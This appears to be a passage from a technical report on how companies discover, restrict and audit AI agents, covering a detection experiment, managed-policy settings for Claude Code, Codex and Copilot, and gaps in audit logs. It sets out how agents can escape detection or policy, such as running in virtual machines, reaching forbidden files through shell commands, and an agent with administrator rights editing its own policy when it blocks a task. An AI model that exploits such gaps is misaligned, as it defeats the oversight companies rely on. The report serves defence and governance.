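Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted ordinary services. Five were routine developer tasks, such as downloading or building software. The last repeatedly ran a common developer command with a setting that had caused a false alarm in an earlier version of the detector.

Each workload had 8 seconds to settle, and the detectors then monitored it for 24. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's, and counted a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs at a given level of rights. For comparison, they tested a detector that matched only the file names of known products, and two behavioural rules. One rule flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other flagged any program that met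 both conditions.

*Precision* is the share of flagged workloads that were agents, and *recall* is the share of agents that the detector flagged. For example, the script-program rule flagged 9 of the 12 agents and 4 harmless workloads, so its precision was 9/13, or 0.69, and its recall was 9/12, or 0.75.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
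| Known file names | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 |
| Behaviour, script programs only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Both behavioural rules raised false alarms about all three twins and about the installation of an npm package. They missed the agent with a local model, which had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer among the laptop's everyday software. Agent Detector found all three AI components as well, while each behavioural rule found only one.

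The detector based on file names found none of the synthetic agents because none was a real product, but it did recognise real products on the same laptop. Agent Detector also did well on these products. Its results matched those of a separate inventory script for all nine tools the script checked: three running, two installed but not running, three with only leftover files, and one absent. The script read much the same sources as Agent Detector, so this agreement is more a check on Agent Detector's logic than an independent test.

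### Why the figures are flattering

Canale and Soulis say that their results overstate how well Agent Detector works. One reason is that two of the detections with ordinary user rights occurred in only three of the five runs, so the recall of 1.00 depends on counting a majority as a success. Another is that they had corrected the detector after seeing it fail on five of these workloads, so the results on those five show that the corrections work, but not how the detector handles cases nobody has examined.

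The third reason is that each scan came only seconds after an agent had started, when its traces were fresh, whereas a company would scan once an hour. To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that called its provider every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned it 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes and detected it in 15 scans, or 38%. In the main test, recall was lower as administrator because the scans in all five administrator runs happened to fall when this agent's connection was closed, not because administrator rights made it harder to find.

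As a rough office example, suppose such an agent works for ten minutes a day and the detector scans at a random moment in each hour. A scan falls within those ten minutes on one day in six, and then finds the agent 38% of the time. The chance of finding it is therefore about 6% on a given day and 72% over 20 working days. For an agent that works through eight hourly scans in a day, the chance is about 98% on that day. So hourly scans could work fairly well for listing the agents that people use regularly, but they are a poor way to learn which agents are running now.

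Even that calculation assumes a provider with its own published addresses. Many AI services share addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector can identify them only while the name remains in the DNS cache. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis kept connections open to four such services and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. After 295 seconds, the detector could no longer identify any of the connections, although all were still open. It stopped recognizing OpenAI within a minute. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that holds one long connection to such a service.

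The precision figures also depend on which harmless workloads Canale and Soulis chose. A third of the workloads were twins they had built to defeat the behavioural rules. Without the twins, the two rules would have had precisions of 0.90 and 0.91.

But agents also made up more than half of the workloads used to calculate precision, and they would be far less common on real computers. Suppose only 1 workload in 20 is an agent, and the script-program rule performs as it did without the twins, when it found 9 of 12 agents and wrongly flagged 1 of 6 other workloads. Fewer than one in five of its alerts would then be correct. Agent Detector raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only nine harmless workloads, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about a third.

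The test supports the argument that the remote service's identity matters, because that was the only difference between the agents and their twins. It doesn't show how accurate Agent Detector would be across a company. Canale and Soulis propose running the detector silently on a group of employees' computers for a few weeks, which would also give a first measure of how common shadow agents are.

### Agents that escape discovery

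Agent Detector missed three more agents, not included in the table, that Canale and Soulis ran separately to test its known limits. One was a home-made agent that reached its model through a service missing from the catalogue. Both behavioural rules flagged it, but they would also have flagged a harmless program that behaved the same way. Adding catalogue entries would help, but the catalogue needs constant updating, as antivirus software does. While writing their paper, Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version of their catalogue lacked some of Anthropic's published addresses.

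Another agent ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. Windows recorded that Python had run, but that record doesn't show that an agent was involved. Canale and Soulis note that many home-made scripts run this briefly. The obvious remedy is to keep continuous EDR records, but this works only if the script contacts a service that the company's rules recognise.

The third agent ran inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs within a real one and has its own operating system, and none of the detectors found it. A virtual machine keeps its own list of processes and connections, so a sensor on the laptop can record that the machine is running but not which programs are inside it. Canale and Soulis tested a Windows feature that runs Linux programs in a virtual machine, and they expect the same gap with containers, a lighter way of isolating software.

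Developers use virtual machines and containers for ordinary reasons, such as testing software on another operating system. Some also run agents in them so that an agent's mistake can't damage the rest of the laptop. This unintentionally hides the agent from the laptop's sensor. A company can install a sensor in each virtual machine it supplies and treat that machine as another endpoint. To address virtual machines that employees create themselves, the company can use application control to decide who may run them, and network discovery to look for connections to AI services.

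Agents that someone deliberately hides are harder to find, and Agent Detector isn't designed to find them. A person with administrator rights on a laptop can switch off a sensor. Canale and Soulis recommend taking those rights away from ordinary users and investigating any computer that sends no scan report for more than a day.

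## Can device policy limit what an agent may do?

Once a company has found an agent and approved it, administrators can often limit it through the channels they use for other software. Several widely used agents read managed settings, so an administrator can write a rule once and deliver it to every laptop. The rule's effectiveness depends on how it reaches the agent and which software enforces it. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents both in detail.

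### From the console to the agent

Suppose a company wants to keep Claude Code away from two kinds of file on its developers' laptops. One is the keys that developers use to sign in to servers, and the other is the files named ".env" in which software projects often keep passwords. The company also wants developers to approve risky actions. Claude Code normally asks before it takes them, but a *bypass mode* skips the prompts. This policy covers both wishes:

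```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(**/.env)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

The entries after "deny" block the reads, and the next line turns off bypass mode. The last line makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from outside the managed policy. Without it, developers could add rules to the company's lists, though they couldn't remove any. The last line also makes Claude Code ignore stricter rules that developers have written for themselves, so the company has to copy any it wants to keep into its own policy.

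According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks for a managed policy in four places, in this order:

| Rank | Source | Location | Can an ordinary user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server | Anthropic's servers or the company's own gateway, with a copy on the laptop | Only the copy, until the next successful download replaces it |
| 2 | Device management or Group Policy | Managed preferences on a Mac, or the machine-wide part of the Windows registry | No |
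| 3 | File | A system folder | No |
| 4 | User's registry | The user's own part of the Windows registry | Yes |

With Intune, for example, the administrator puts the policy into a profile and assigns it to the developers' laptops. Each laptop downloads the profile the next time it contacts Intune and saves the policy in the machine-wide part of its registry, the database where Windows and many programs keep their settings. When a developer starts Claude Code, the program reads the policy, checks its format and gives it priority over the developer's own settings.

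Later that day, the model proposes reading a key file to test a connection to a server. Claude Code compares the file's path with the deny list, finds a match and returns a refusal to the model without the read tool ever opening the file.

### How a correct policy can fail to apply

This policy can stop working by accident. Suppose that, some months later, a colleague who manages the company's Claude subscription sets a default model for everyone in Anthropic's admin console. Because the server now delivers a setting, it becomes the highest-ranked source, and by default Claude Code uses only that source. The deny rules remain in every laptop's registry but no longer have any effect. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped.

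Anthropic makes exceptions for some settings, including the list of forbidden MCP servers, which recent versions of Claude Code read from every source that an administrator controls. A company can also merge all of those sources, but it has to turn merging on in the highest-ranked one. The team that runs Intune therefore can't by itself protect its rules from a server policy.

Another mistake is to rely on the user's part of the registry to enforce policy. A set-up script can write there without special rights, but so can the developer and any program running with the developer's rights, including the agent. Anthropic advises companies to treat this location as "a convenience default rather than an enforcement channel".

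Overly strict file permissions can also disable a policy. Claude Code runs under the developer's account, so if an administrator makes the policy file readable only by the system account, Claude Code can't read it and starts without that policy. A typing error that breaks the file's format is less dangerous, because Claude Code won't start and somebody will report the problem to the help desk.

Timing matters most for policies that come from the server. Claude Code downloads them when it starts and checks for changes every hour, so a new deny rule may take up to an hour to reach a running session. According to Anthropic, a few changes take effect only at the next start, including a new destination for the agent's logs. Others require the developer's approval. Any new hook, for instance, must be approved in an interactive session because it runs commands on the laptop. If the developer rejects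 it, Claude Code closes.

On a new laptop, a Claude Code session can start before it has downloaded the rules from Anthropic's server, and if the download fails, the session continues without them. A company can prevent this by requiring a fresh download at every start, but then nobody can start Claude Code when the server is unreachable.

Some sessions never receive the server's policy. Developers who reach Claude through another cloud provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, don't get it unless the company runs its own gateway. Cowork, another agent in Anthropic's desktop app, doesn't get it either, even though it runs on Claude Code. When Cowork runs directly on the laptop, it reads the policy from device management or the local file. If the company makes it run in a full virtual machine for safety, it can no longer read either one, so the company's other rules don't apply. Sessions in Anthropic's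 cloud can't read the laptop's policy either.

### Why a rule on one tool does not cover another

In the example, Claude Code, the agent's own software, refused to open the key file. It could enforce the rule only because the request came through a tool that it checks. An operating system can enforce a rule at a lower level because its core, the *kernel*, handles every request by any program to open a file, start a program or make a connection.

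An agent usually has several ways to reach the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of a company that forbids Claude's tool for fetching web pages but still lets it run shell commands. Claude can then use ordinary download programs to reach any web address. The company could forbid those programs by name, but such a rule checks the text of a command, and there are many ways to write a command that does the same job. This can happen without an attacker, because the model may try another tool when one fails in order to finish its task.

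Administrators can forbid OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to read certain files, according to *Managed configuration*, OpenAI's guide to managing the agent. On Windows, as of June 2026, that ban covered Codex's own file tools but not the commands it ran in a shell.

A *sandbox* closes much of this gap. The agent's software runs each command under restrictions that the operating system enforces on the command and every program it starts. If any of these programs tries to open a forbidden file, the kernel blocks the attempt, however the model worded the command. A network allowlist can similarly block connections to any domain not on the list. In Claude Code, the sandbox also uses the file paths in the company's deny rules, according to the *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a tool from the security company PromptArmor. The two entries in the example would then cover shell commands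 as well as the read tool.

The sandbox is off by default, though, and PromptArmor lists it only for macOS, Linux and the Windows feature that runs Linux programs. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless the company has set another option that makes Claude Code exit. The kernel enforces the sandbox's limits, but the agent's software still has to set up the sandbox properly.

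Application control doesn't depend on the agent in this way. It can block an unapproved agent completely or stop an approved one from launching a forbidden program. Claude Code's managed settings can't block an unapproved agent, because they apply only to Claude Code. But application control restricts which programs run, not which files they open, so an allowed program can generally open any file the employee can. It also has trouble with homemade agents. An agent written as a Python script runs inside Python, so blocking it by program would mean blocking Python, which many developers need for their other scripts.

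Even a well-configured sandbox controls access by file path and network address, and many of the limits that companies want can't be expressed that way. The analyst's agent in the earlier example needs the mail service, so that service has to be on its allowlist. The sandbox then can't let the agent draft an email but stop it from sending one. That limit has to come from the mail service or from a rule on the agent's mail tool. Sandboxes are therefore most useful for keeping an agent away from things it never needs, such as sign-in keys, other people's folders and unknown websites.

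### How Codex and Copilot differ

Codex and GitHub Copilot have rules much like Claude Code's, but they combine competing policies differently. Codex merges them setting by setting. If the server's policy only restricts which approval modes developers may choose and the laptop's policy has a list of forbidden files, both apply. If both policies have such a list, Codex uses only the higher-ranked one, even if it is empty.

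Copilot is the strictest of the three. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, a deny rule from any managed source applies to everyone, whatever the other sources contain. An action can go ahead without a prompt only if every source that has a list of such actions permits it. This design suits companies where several teams write policies, because a colleague's unrelated change can't cancel a deny rule. One team's mistake can block everyone's work, but the company would notice that sooner than a missing rule.

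The settings can still be confusing because VS Code has its own device policies, and some overlap with Copilot's managed settings. Microsoft warns in *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* that VS Code doesn't merge the two, and recommends that companies use only one for each control where possible.

OpenAI also separates *requirements*, which users can't override, from *managed defaults*, which they can change during a session. Other products have both kinds of setting but don't always distinguish them as clearly. In Claude Code, for example, the model a company sets is only a default. To restrict which models users can choose, the company has to set a separate list of available models.

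Turning off bypass mode is also narrower than it sounds, because similar modes have their own switches. Copilot has "assisted permissions", which let some commands run without manual approval, and Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides what to block. The example policy leaves Claude Code's auto mode available. Copilot's "ask" rules are a better option for the most sensitive actions. If an administrator writes one for publishing code, for example, Copilot requests fresh approval every time, regardless of mode or earlier approval.

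The documentation for all three products describes weaker enforcement on Windows than on macOS or Linux. Copilot's sandbox can send network traffic through a local proxy that checks each destination. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox prevents programs from bypassing the proxy, but on Windows it relies on them to follow the proxy settings. This weakness, the limit on Codex's file rules, and the lack of a Windows version of Claude Code's sandbox together leave a large gap, because many companies run mostly Windows laptops.

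These controls are also very new. In June 2026, GitHub introduced the first rule of this kind for Copilot, which turns off bypass mode (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). In early July, it added delivery through Intune, Jamf and Group Policy (GitHub, 2026), and by the end of that month it had extended the settings to Copilot's desktop app and cloud agent (GitHub, 2026).

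### What Windows and browsers can enforce

Microsoft has tried two approaches to limiting agents in Windows itself. The first uses agent workspaces and agent connectors, which Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced in November 2025. An agent workspace is a separate desktop where an agent works under its own Windows account. Agent connectors are MCP servers that developers register with Windows. Windows passes their traffic through a proxy that checks permissions and logs each call. Administrators can switch both features on or off through Group Policy or Intune, and can set a minimum security level for connectors.

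In April 2026, Microsoft listed these settings only for preview versions of Windows and only for some editions, including Enterprise and Education but not Pro. Each setting defaulted to "User in control", which let the employee decide unless an administrator changed it. The settings apply only to agents that use this Windows framework. An agent that starts its own MCP servers, as Claude Code can, doesn't need the connectors, so switching them off probably wouldn't affect it.

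The second approach is *Microsoft Execution Containers*, or MXC. Microsoft (2026) released an early preview in June, arguing that agents should be able to do useful work without the full authority of the user's session. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use. Windows then runs the agent, or only the code and tools it uses, in a suitable container and blocks access to everything else.

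*Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Windows blog post announcing that MXC was generally available, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. It needs to change the website's files and may need to read the live server's settings, but it should not change those settings. The agent might decide that changing them is the quickest way to finish the task, but with MXC, Windows should refuse the change regardless. The agent also can't widen its own permissions.

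On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) took a more important step for administrators, saying that Intune was rolling out policies for these containers. Administrators can use the policies to limit access to files and the network, and Windows enforces those limits. This comes closer than anything else in this section to what a company would want. But the policies cover only supported agents, so their value depends on how many products adopt MXC. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) reviewed that month's announcements from an administrator's perspective and found that almost everything new for Intune was still in preview or private preview.

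Intune also gained a preview policy for unwanted agents. If a Windows computer has a listed agent, Intune marks the computer as noncompliant, and the company directory can then block it from company resources until the employee removes the agent. Burgerhout points out that companies already use the same mechanism for outdated systems and unencrypted disks. The policy protects mail and shared files, but it doesn't stop the agent from running or accessing files already on the laptop. Microsoft's example identifies agents by the product codes in Windows installer packages, so agents that come in other forms would need another control.

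Sometimes an older, cruder setting is enough. Microsoft offers a Group Policy setting that turns off Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio, its editor for large software projects. The setting blocks safe and unsafe uses alike, which is fine for a company that wants no agents in that editor.

Browsers need their own policies. Chrome and Edge both accept settings from Group Policy and device management, and administrators have long used these settings to decide which extensions employees may install and to block extensions from particular websites. The same settings work for a browser agent that is an extension. For an agent built into the browser, the browser's maker has to provide a separate switch.

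A third kind of agent controls the browser from outside, and the switch for it is in the agent's own settings. Codex, for example, has separate switches for its built-in browser, its use of web pages, and *computer use*, meaning control of the screen, mouse and keyboard. Copilot also has a switch for computer use. A company that wants to keep agents off its payroll website would have to restrict all three kinds. It may be easier to set the limit in the payroll system, for instance by requiring a second factor before each payment.

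### Lists of allowed MCP servers

Each MCP server gives an agent new tools, so a company may want to approve servers one by one. GitHub made this possible for Copilot in August (*MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026), and Claude Code and Codex have similar lists. An allowlist lets the agent start only the listed servers, while a denylist blocks only the listed servers. In Copilot, a server on both lists is blocked.

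Administrators can identify a server by its name, by its web address if it is remote, or by the exact command that starts it if it is local. Names are the weakest identifier because, as GitHub warns, users choose them and can give any program an approved name. Codex avoids the problem by requiring both the name and the command or address to match.

Rules that match exact commands are better, but they suit allowlists more than denylists. One of GitHub's sample rules forbids a server that gives the agent access to the entire disk. If a developer starts the same server for one very large folder instead, the command is different and the rule doesn't match. An allowlist would block that command because nobody had approved it.

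Even when an allowlist specifies an exact command, the code that command runs can change. GitHub's sample allowlist approves a browser-control server by a command that specifies the "latest" version of a package, so the approval also covers any new code the package's maker releases. A company can approve a specific version instead, but someone then has to update the list for each release.

Small differences in configuration also change which servers an agent can use. In both Copilot and Codex, leaving out the allowlist permits every server, while an empty allowlist blocks all of them except Copilot's built-in ones. Claude Code lets developers add their own entries to the company's allowlist unless the administrator turns on a separate lock. If the administrator turns on the lock without providing an allowlist, Claude Code loads every server that isn't on the denylist.

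An allowlist controls which MCP servers may start, but not what they do afterwards. In the analyst's task, an approved database server could still run any query that the analyst's account permits. An agent with a shell might also reach the same database through an ordinary client program, without using an MCP server. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes a page where administrators can allow or block tools, such as Microsoft's own MCP servers, for the whole organisation. For most databases and business systems, though, the most reliable limit is probably an account with narrower permissions.

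### Taking away administrator rights

Managed settings are only as secure as the place where they are stored. An employee with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the machine-wide registry and the system folders, and so can any program that runs with those rights. On Windows, even an administrator's programs normally start with ordinary rights and need approval to get more. But if a developer approves full rights for a command window and starts an agent in it, every command the agent runs also has full rights. The agent could then change its own policy, perhaps only because the policy blocked its task.

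Device management can reapply the policy at regular intervals, which reverses such changes but leaves a gap until the next run. Removing administrator rights is more reliable. For employees who sometimes need those rights, Windows offers Administrator protection, which grants them only when the user approves a particular task and keeps them in a separate, hidden account. Microsoft says the feature is now generally available, and companies can turn it on through Intune or Group Policy. Microsoft has also included it in its recommended security settings for recent versions of Windows 11.

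Server-delivered settings provide weaker control. Anthropic describes them as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user can bypass them without administrator rights on a laptop the employer doesn't manage. It recommends enrolled devices and device-level policies for companies that need stronger enforcement. A company that allows agents on employees' private computers should therefore expect little from these settings.

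Removing administrator rights does little to protect the employee's data from the agent, because an agent using an ordinary account can still read, change or delete the employee's documents, mail and customer records. The main benefit is that the company's other limits stay in place.

### Do the policies hold?

Most of what is known about these controls comes from the companies that make them. Their documentation describes how the controls should behave, which is weaker evidence than an independent test on real laptops. But the documentation is fairly good evidence of any weaknesses it lists, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

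The documentation also records flaws that no longer apply. Until a recent version of Claude Code, one invalid value in the sandbox settings could make the program discard almost all of the company's sandbox rules. An older version of GitHub's reference said that turning off bypass mode in Copilot's command-line program didn't block several narrower options for skipping approval. The current version says those options no longer have any effect. Both flaws affected administrators who had written a sensible policy and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

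Old versions of an agent may still have flaws that newer ones have fixed. Administrators can set a minimum version for Claude Code, which stops outdated copies from starting. This setting doesn't end sessions already running, and a developer may leave a session open for weeks.

Anthropic provides commands that show which policy is active on a laptop and which entries Claude Code has dropped. These are worth running before a wide rollout, but they show only that the policy has reached the laptop. To test whether the policy blocks access, a company could put a harmless file in a forbidden folder on a test laptop and ask the agent for its contents, first through the read tool and then through a shell command. It would need to repeat the test on each operating system it uses and after major updates.

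## Can administrators reconstruct what an agent did?

Even with good policies, an agent can do harm using access the company meant it to have. Suppose the report the analyst's agent emailed to the account manager turns out to contain another customer's prices. The company will want to know where the prices came from, whether the analyst asked for them and who else received them. It will probably need more than one record to answer all three questions.

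### What each record can answer

An investigator might have five kinds of record.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it can answer | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system events | EDR sensor on the laptop | Which program opened a file or started another program | What the program did with the file's contents |
| Network log | Proxy | Which services the laptop contacted, and how much data it sent | The contents, unless the company decrypts traffic |
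| Application audit log | Mail service, file server or database | Which account read, changed or sent an item | Whether the person or the agent was using the account |
| Agent telemetry | The agent's own software | Which tools the agent called, and whether a person approved each call | Often the text of requests and results |
| Session transcript | The agent's provider, or a file on the laptop | What the employee asked, what the agent tried and what came back | Anything that never reached the model |

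EDR records also help administrators discover agents, but an investigation needs more detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on agent records, gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct it. The paper therefore proposes two measures, *action coverage rate*, which is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and *record fidelity*, which is whether each entry has enough detail for reconstruction. A log with entries for 38 of an agent's 40 actions has 95% coverage, but administrators can't use it to explain the stray prices if the entry for the database query lacks the query.

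*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also recommends that companies using the agent protect these logs so that any tampering is evident. The commercial records described below fall short of this standard, mostly in what they capture of the agent's reasoning.

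### Whose name is in the log?

Under delegated access, the mail service may record the analyst as the sender even if the agent sent the report. The problem is worst when an agent works in a browser where the employee has already signed in. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the traffic a website receives from the Cowork agent's browser looks like traffic from the employee's device. An investigator may then be unable to tell from the website's log whether the employee or the agent acted. EDR records or a transcript from the same minutes might show which one did, but only if the company kept them and the clocks were synchronized.

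An agent identity can fix much of this. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, gives an agent its own entry in the company directory, with owners and sign-in logs. When the agent acts for an employee, the records can name both. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* shows how this works with a test in which an agent sent a suspicious invoice email from an employee's mailbox.

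Graeber needed three logs to reconstruct what the agent did. The mail log listed the agent's identifier, the employee's account, the recipient and the subject line, but the network address it listed was Microsoft's. The real source address was in a log of API requests to Microsoft 365. The sign-in log contained the agent's name and the permissions it had received. Graeber matched entries across the logs by shared identifiers, such as the ID of the token the agent had used.

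Even then, Graeber had to infer that the agent was acting for a person, because Microsoft has no field that records this directly. The sign-in entry marked the program as an agent and the account as "not agentic", and Graeber knew from earlier tests that this combination means delegated access. None of the three logs contained the employee's request, so they show that an agent sent the email, but not whether the employee asked for it or the agent was following a prompt injection.

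Administrators also have to know where to look, because Microsoft records agents' actions under older account types. An agent identity appears as a service principal (an account for a program), and an agent with its own user account appears as a user. Microsoft has added a field that marks agents in its directory logs and a filter for their sign-ins. But according to Microsoft's FAQ as of May 2026, the log of program requests did not separate agents from other accounts, so investigators had to combine it with the sign-in log, as Graeber did.

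Many agents still have no identity of their own. In *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, Scalzi (2026) says each managed agent gets an Entra Agent ID, which leaves out shadow agents and homemade scripts that use an employee's sign-in. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) said it was extending the identities to agents from connected platforms, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Salesforce, and would finish in December. A company still has to connect each platform. Microsoft also announced identity controls for local agents that would let security staff restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee.

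Separate identities can also make an agent's work harder to find. For example, when a scheduled Cowork task runs in Anthropic's cloud, its session belongs to an agent rather than to a user. An investigator who filters these sessions by the employee's account won't see any of the task's runs. Another field in Anthropic's records normally names the person who started the session, but the records don't include the task's name or schedule.

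### How Anthropic filled the gap in Cowork's records

At first, companies had almost no central record of what Cowork did. In late March 2026, when Cowork was still a research preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in the company's audit logs, data exports or Compliance API. A customer's compliance staff, or their software, use the *Compliance API* to retrieve records from Anthropic. Cowork kept its conversation history on each employee's computer, and administrators could not export it centrally. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. But it had switched Cowork on by default, so a company that missed the warning could have had sessions that its audit logs did not capture without deciding to allow them.

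Companies could already collect some telemetry through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending records of software activity to a monitoring system. Anthropic expanded this telemetry when it made Cowork generally available, on 9 April according to Tech Edition's *Claude Cowork expands into shared workplace infrastructure*. The new events covered tool calls, the files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person approved each action or Cowork took it automatically, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*.

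In August, Anthropic began a beta that gave customers on its Enterprise plan transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). Companies on the cheaper Team plan can still collect only telemetry. For sessions on an employee's computer, Anthropic builds the transcript on its own servers from the requests that reach its models, so deleting the local history doesn't delete the company's copy.

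Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, which describes the service as of autumn 2026, lists several kinds of session that it doesn't return:

- Claude Code sessions that use a developer key instead of an Enterprise account
- sessions that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud, including scheduled ones
- local sessions under an agreement that Anthropic keeps no data
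- local sessions that ended before the company's capture began

The policies on Anthropic's server may also not apply to sessions run through Bedrock, so the same developers can be left out of both the company's rules and its transcripts. Telemetry can fill part of this gap because the company collects it on its own systems.

The transcripts are incomplete too. They include the employee's requests, the model's answers, and the text of tool calls and results, but never the model's *thinking blocks*, in which it reasons before it answers. They also leave out the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives at the start), the configuration of MCP servers, and the contents of images and PDFs. If the other customer's prices came from a PDF that the agent had sent to the model, the transcript would have a placeholder instead of the file's contents.

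By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a result after 10,000 bytes. Investigators can and should ask for more, up to about a megabyte, because a long database result could easily exceed the default. If someone interrupts the model while it is writing, the transcript omits the unfinished answer. This could remove useful evidence, since an employee is most likely to interrupt an agent when it starts doing something wrong.

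For local sessions, Anthropic states that transcripts show what someone asked Claude to do and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If the agent started a script that copied forty files and returned no record of doing so, the transcript would show only the script's launch. An EDR sensor could record the copying, and Anthropic now has a beta that lets companies run their own sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine.

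### Why telemetry is still useful

Telemetry can reach the company's monitoring system during a session, whereas someone has to request a transcript. Telemetry also records approvals, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a transcript field for those. Each telemetry event includes an identifier for the request that caused it, so an investigator can collect everything Cowork did in response to one instruction. In the case of the stray prices, these records could show whether the analyst approved the email or Cowork sent it under a standing permission.

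The main weakness of Claude Cowork's OpenTelemetry data is that it may contain little text. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions of the desktop app send only metadata (such as the tool's name, the time and whether the call succeeded) unless the company deploys a device policy that adds content. Some older versions send content unless a policy turns it off. Sessions that employees start on the web or a phone send only metadata, regardless of the policy. The metadata includes employees' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect, so even the minimal setting raises privacy questions.

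According to Anthropic's technical reference, the telemetry for local sessions also comes from the employee's computer by default, and that computer has to be able to reach the company's collector. Sessions already running keep their old settings when an administrator changes the configuration. Anthropic says that telemetry doesn't replace audit logs for compliance.

Anthropic's conventional audit logs are the narrowest of its records. According to *Access audit logs*, an export covers the past 180 days and leaves out chat titles and content. Administrators can use it to find out who changed a setting, but not what an agent wrote.

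### Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

Microsoft has the broadest records because it also runs the directory, the mail service and often the security sensor. Its compliance product, Purview, audits Microsoft 365 Copilot and can receive Claude records through Anthropic's Compliance API. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, reports that Microsoft is extending Purview's audits to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot's command-line program and OpenClaw. For agents on some connected platforms, Microsoft also shows what someone asked the agent, which tools it called and whether it succeeded.

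But an administrator has to put these records together. Scalzi explains that Copilot's activity goes to Purview, while Defender covers the agents that companies build themselves and some local agents. Many of the features need an Agent 365 licence or Microsoft's most expensive plan. Some logs are on by default, but administrators have to switch on others, so a company could own the right product and still find after an incident that nobody had turned on the relevant log.

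OpenAI also has a Compliance API for its Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* says the API captures transcripts and summaries of recorded meetings, but this doesn't show whether it captures what agents do. Codex can send OpenTelemetry events to a company's own system, but as with Cowork, the events leave out the text of requests by default.

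Google gives Workspace administrators log events for its Gemini assistant, and its archiving tool, Vault, can search and export conversations with the Gemini app. Those records work well for a legal search for what an employee typed, but they are less useful for an agent that a company builds on Google's cloud, where the developers largely decide what to log.

Anthropic's records have the longest list of known gaps here, partly because Anthropic documents the gaps in detail. Before relying on any provider, a company should ask which kinds of session are missing from that provider's records.

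### When the log itself is wrong

An audit log may miss actions it is supposed to record. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let users get summaries of files without an entry in the audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, the security researcher Zack Korman reported the fault, and Microsoft rated it "important" but reportedly chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that companies did not know their logs might be incomplete. It describes no specific case of harm, but such a gap would make harm hard to detect.

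Another fault affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in August and September 2025, Microsoft's logs omitted four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft had documented as logged. Three were changes to who could use an agent, how users signed in to it, and whether it kept its own logs. The fourth was the publication of a new version. Microsoft had fixed all four by October, but in November Datadog found that two were missing again, and in March 2026 they still appeared only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

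Datadog sells security monitoring, but its method is simple enough for other companies to repeat. It created a test agent, changed the settings, waited a day for late log entries, and compared the log with what it had done. Without a check like this, an investigator can't safely treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

### What a complete transcript would prove

A full transcript of the analyst's session would show the request, each tool call, the results and any reasons the model gave. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (2026) found that investigators can often trace this chain from request to action in OpenClaw's session files. The study sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started on its own, and those that can't be classified. If the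 analyst had asked for "recent prices for comparison", the stray prices would probably count as derived from an ambiguous instruction.

This is often enough to decide what to fix. For example, the company could narrow the agent's access to the sales database or tell the analyst to word requests more carefully. It is weaker evidence of why the model chose one action over another. The model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not match the process that produced the action. Repeating the session may not help either, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The OpenClaw study concludes that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation.

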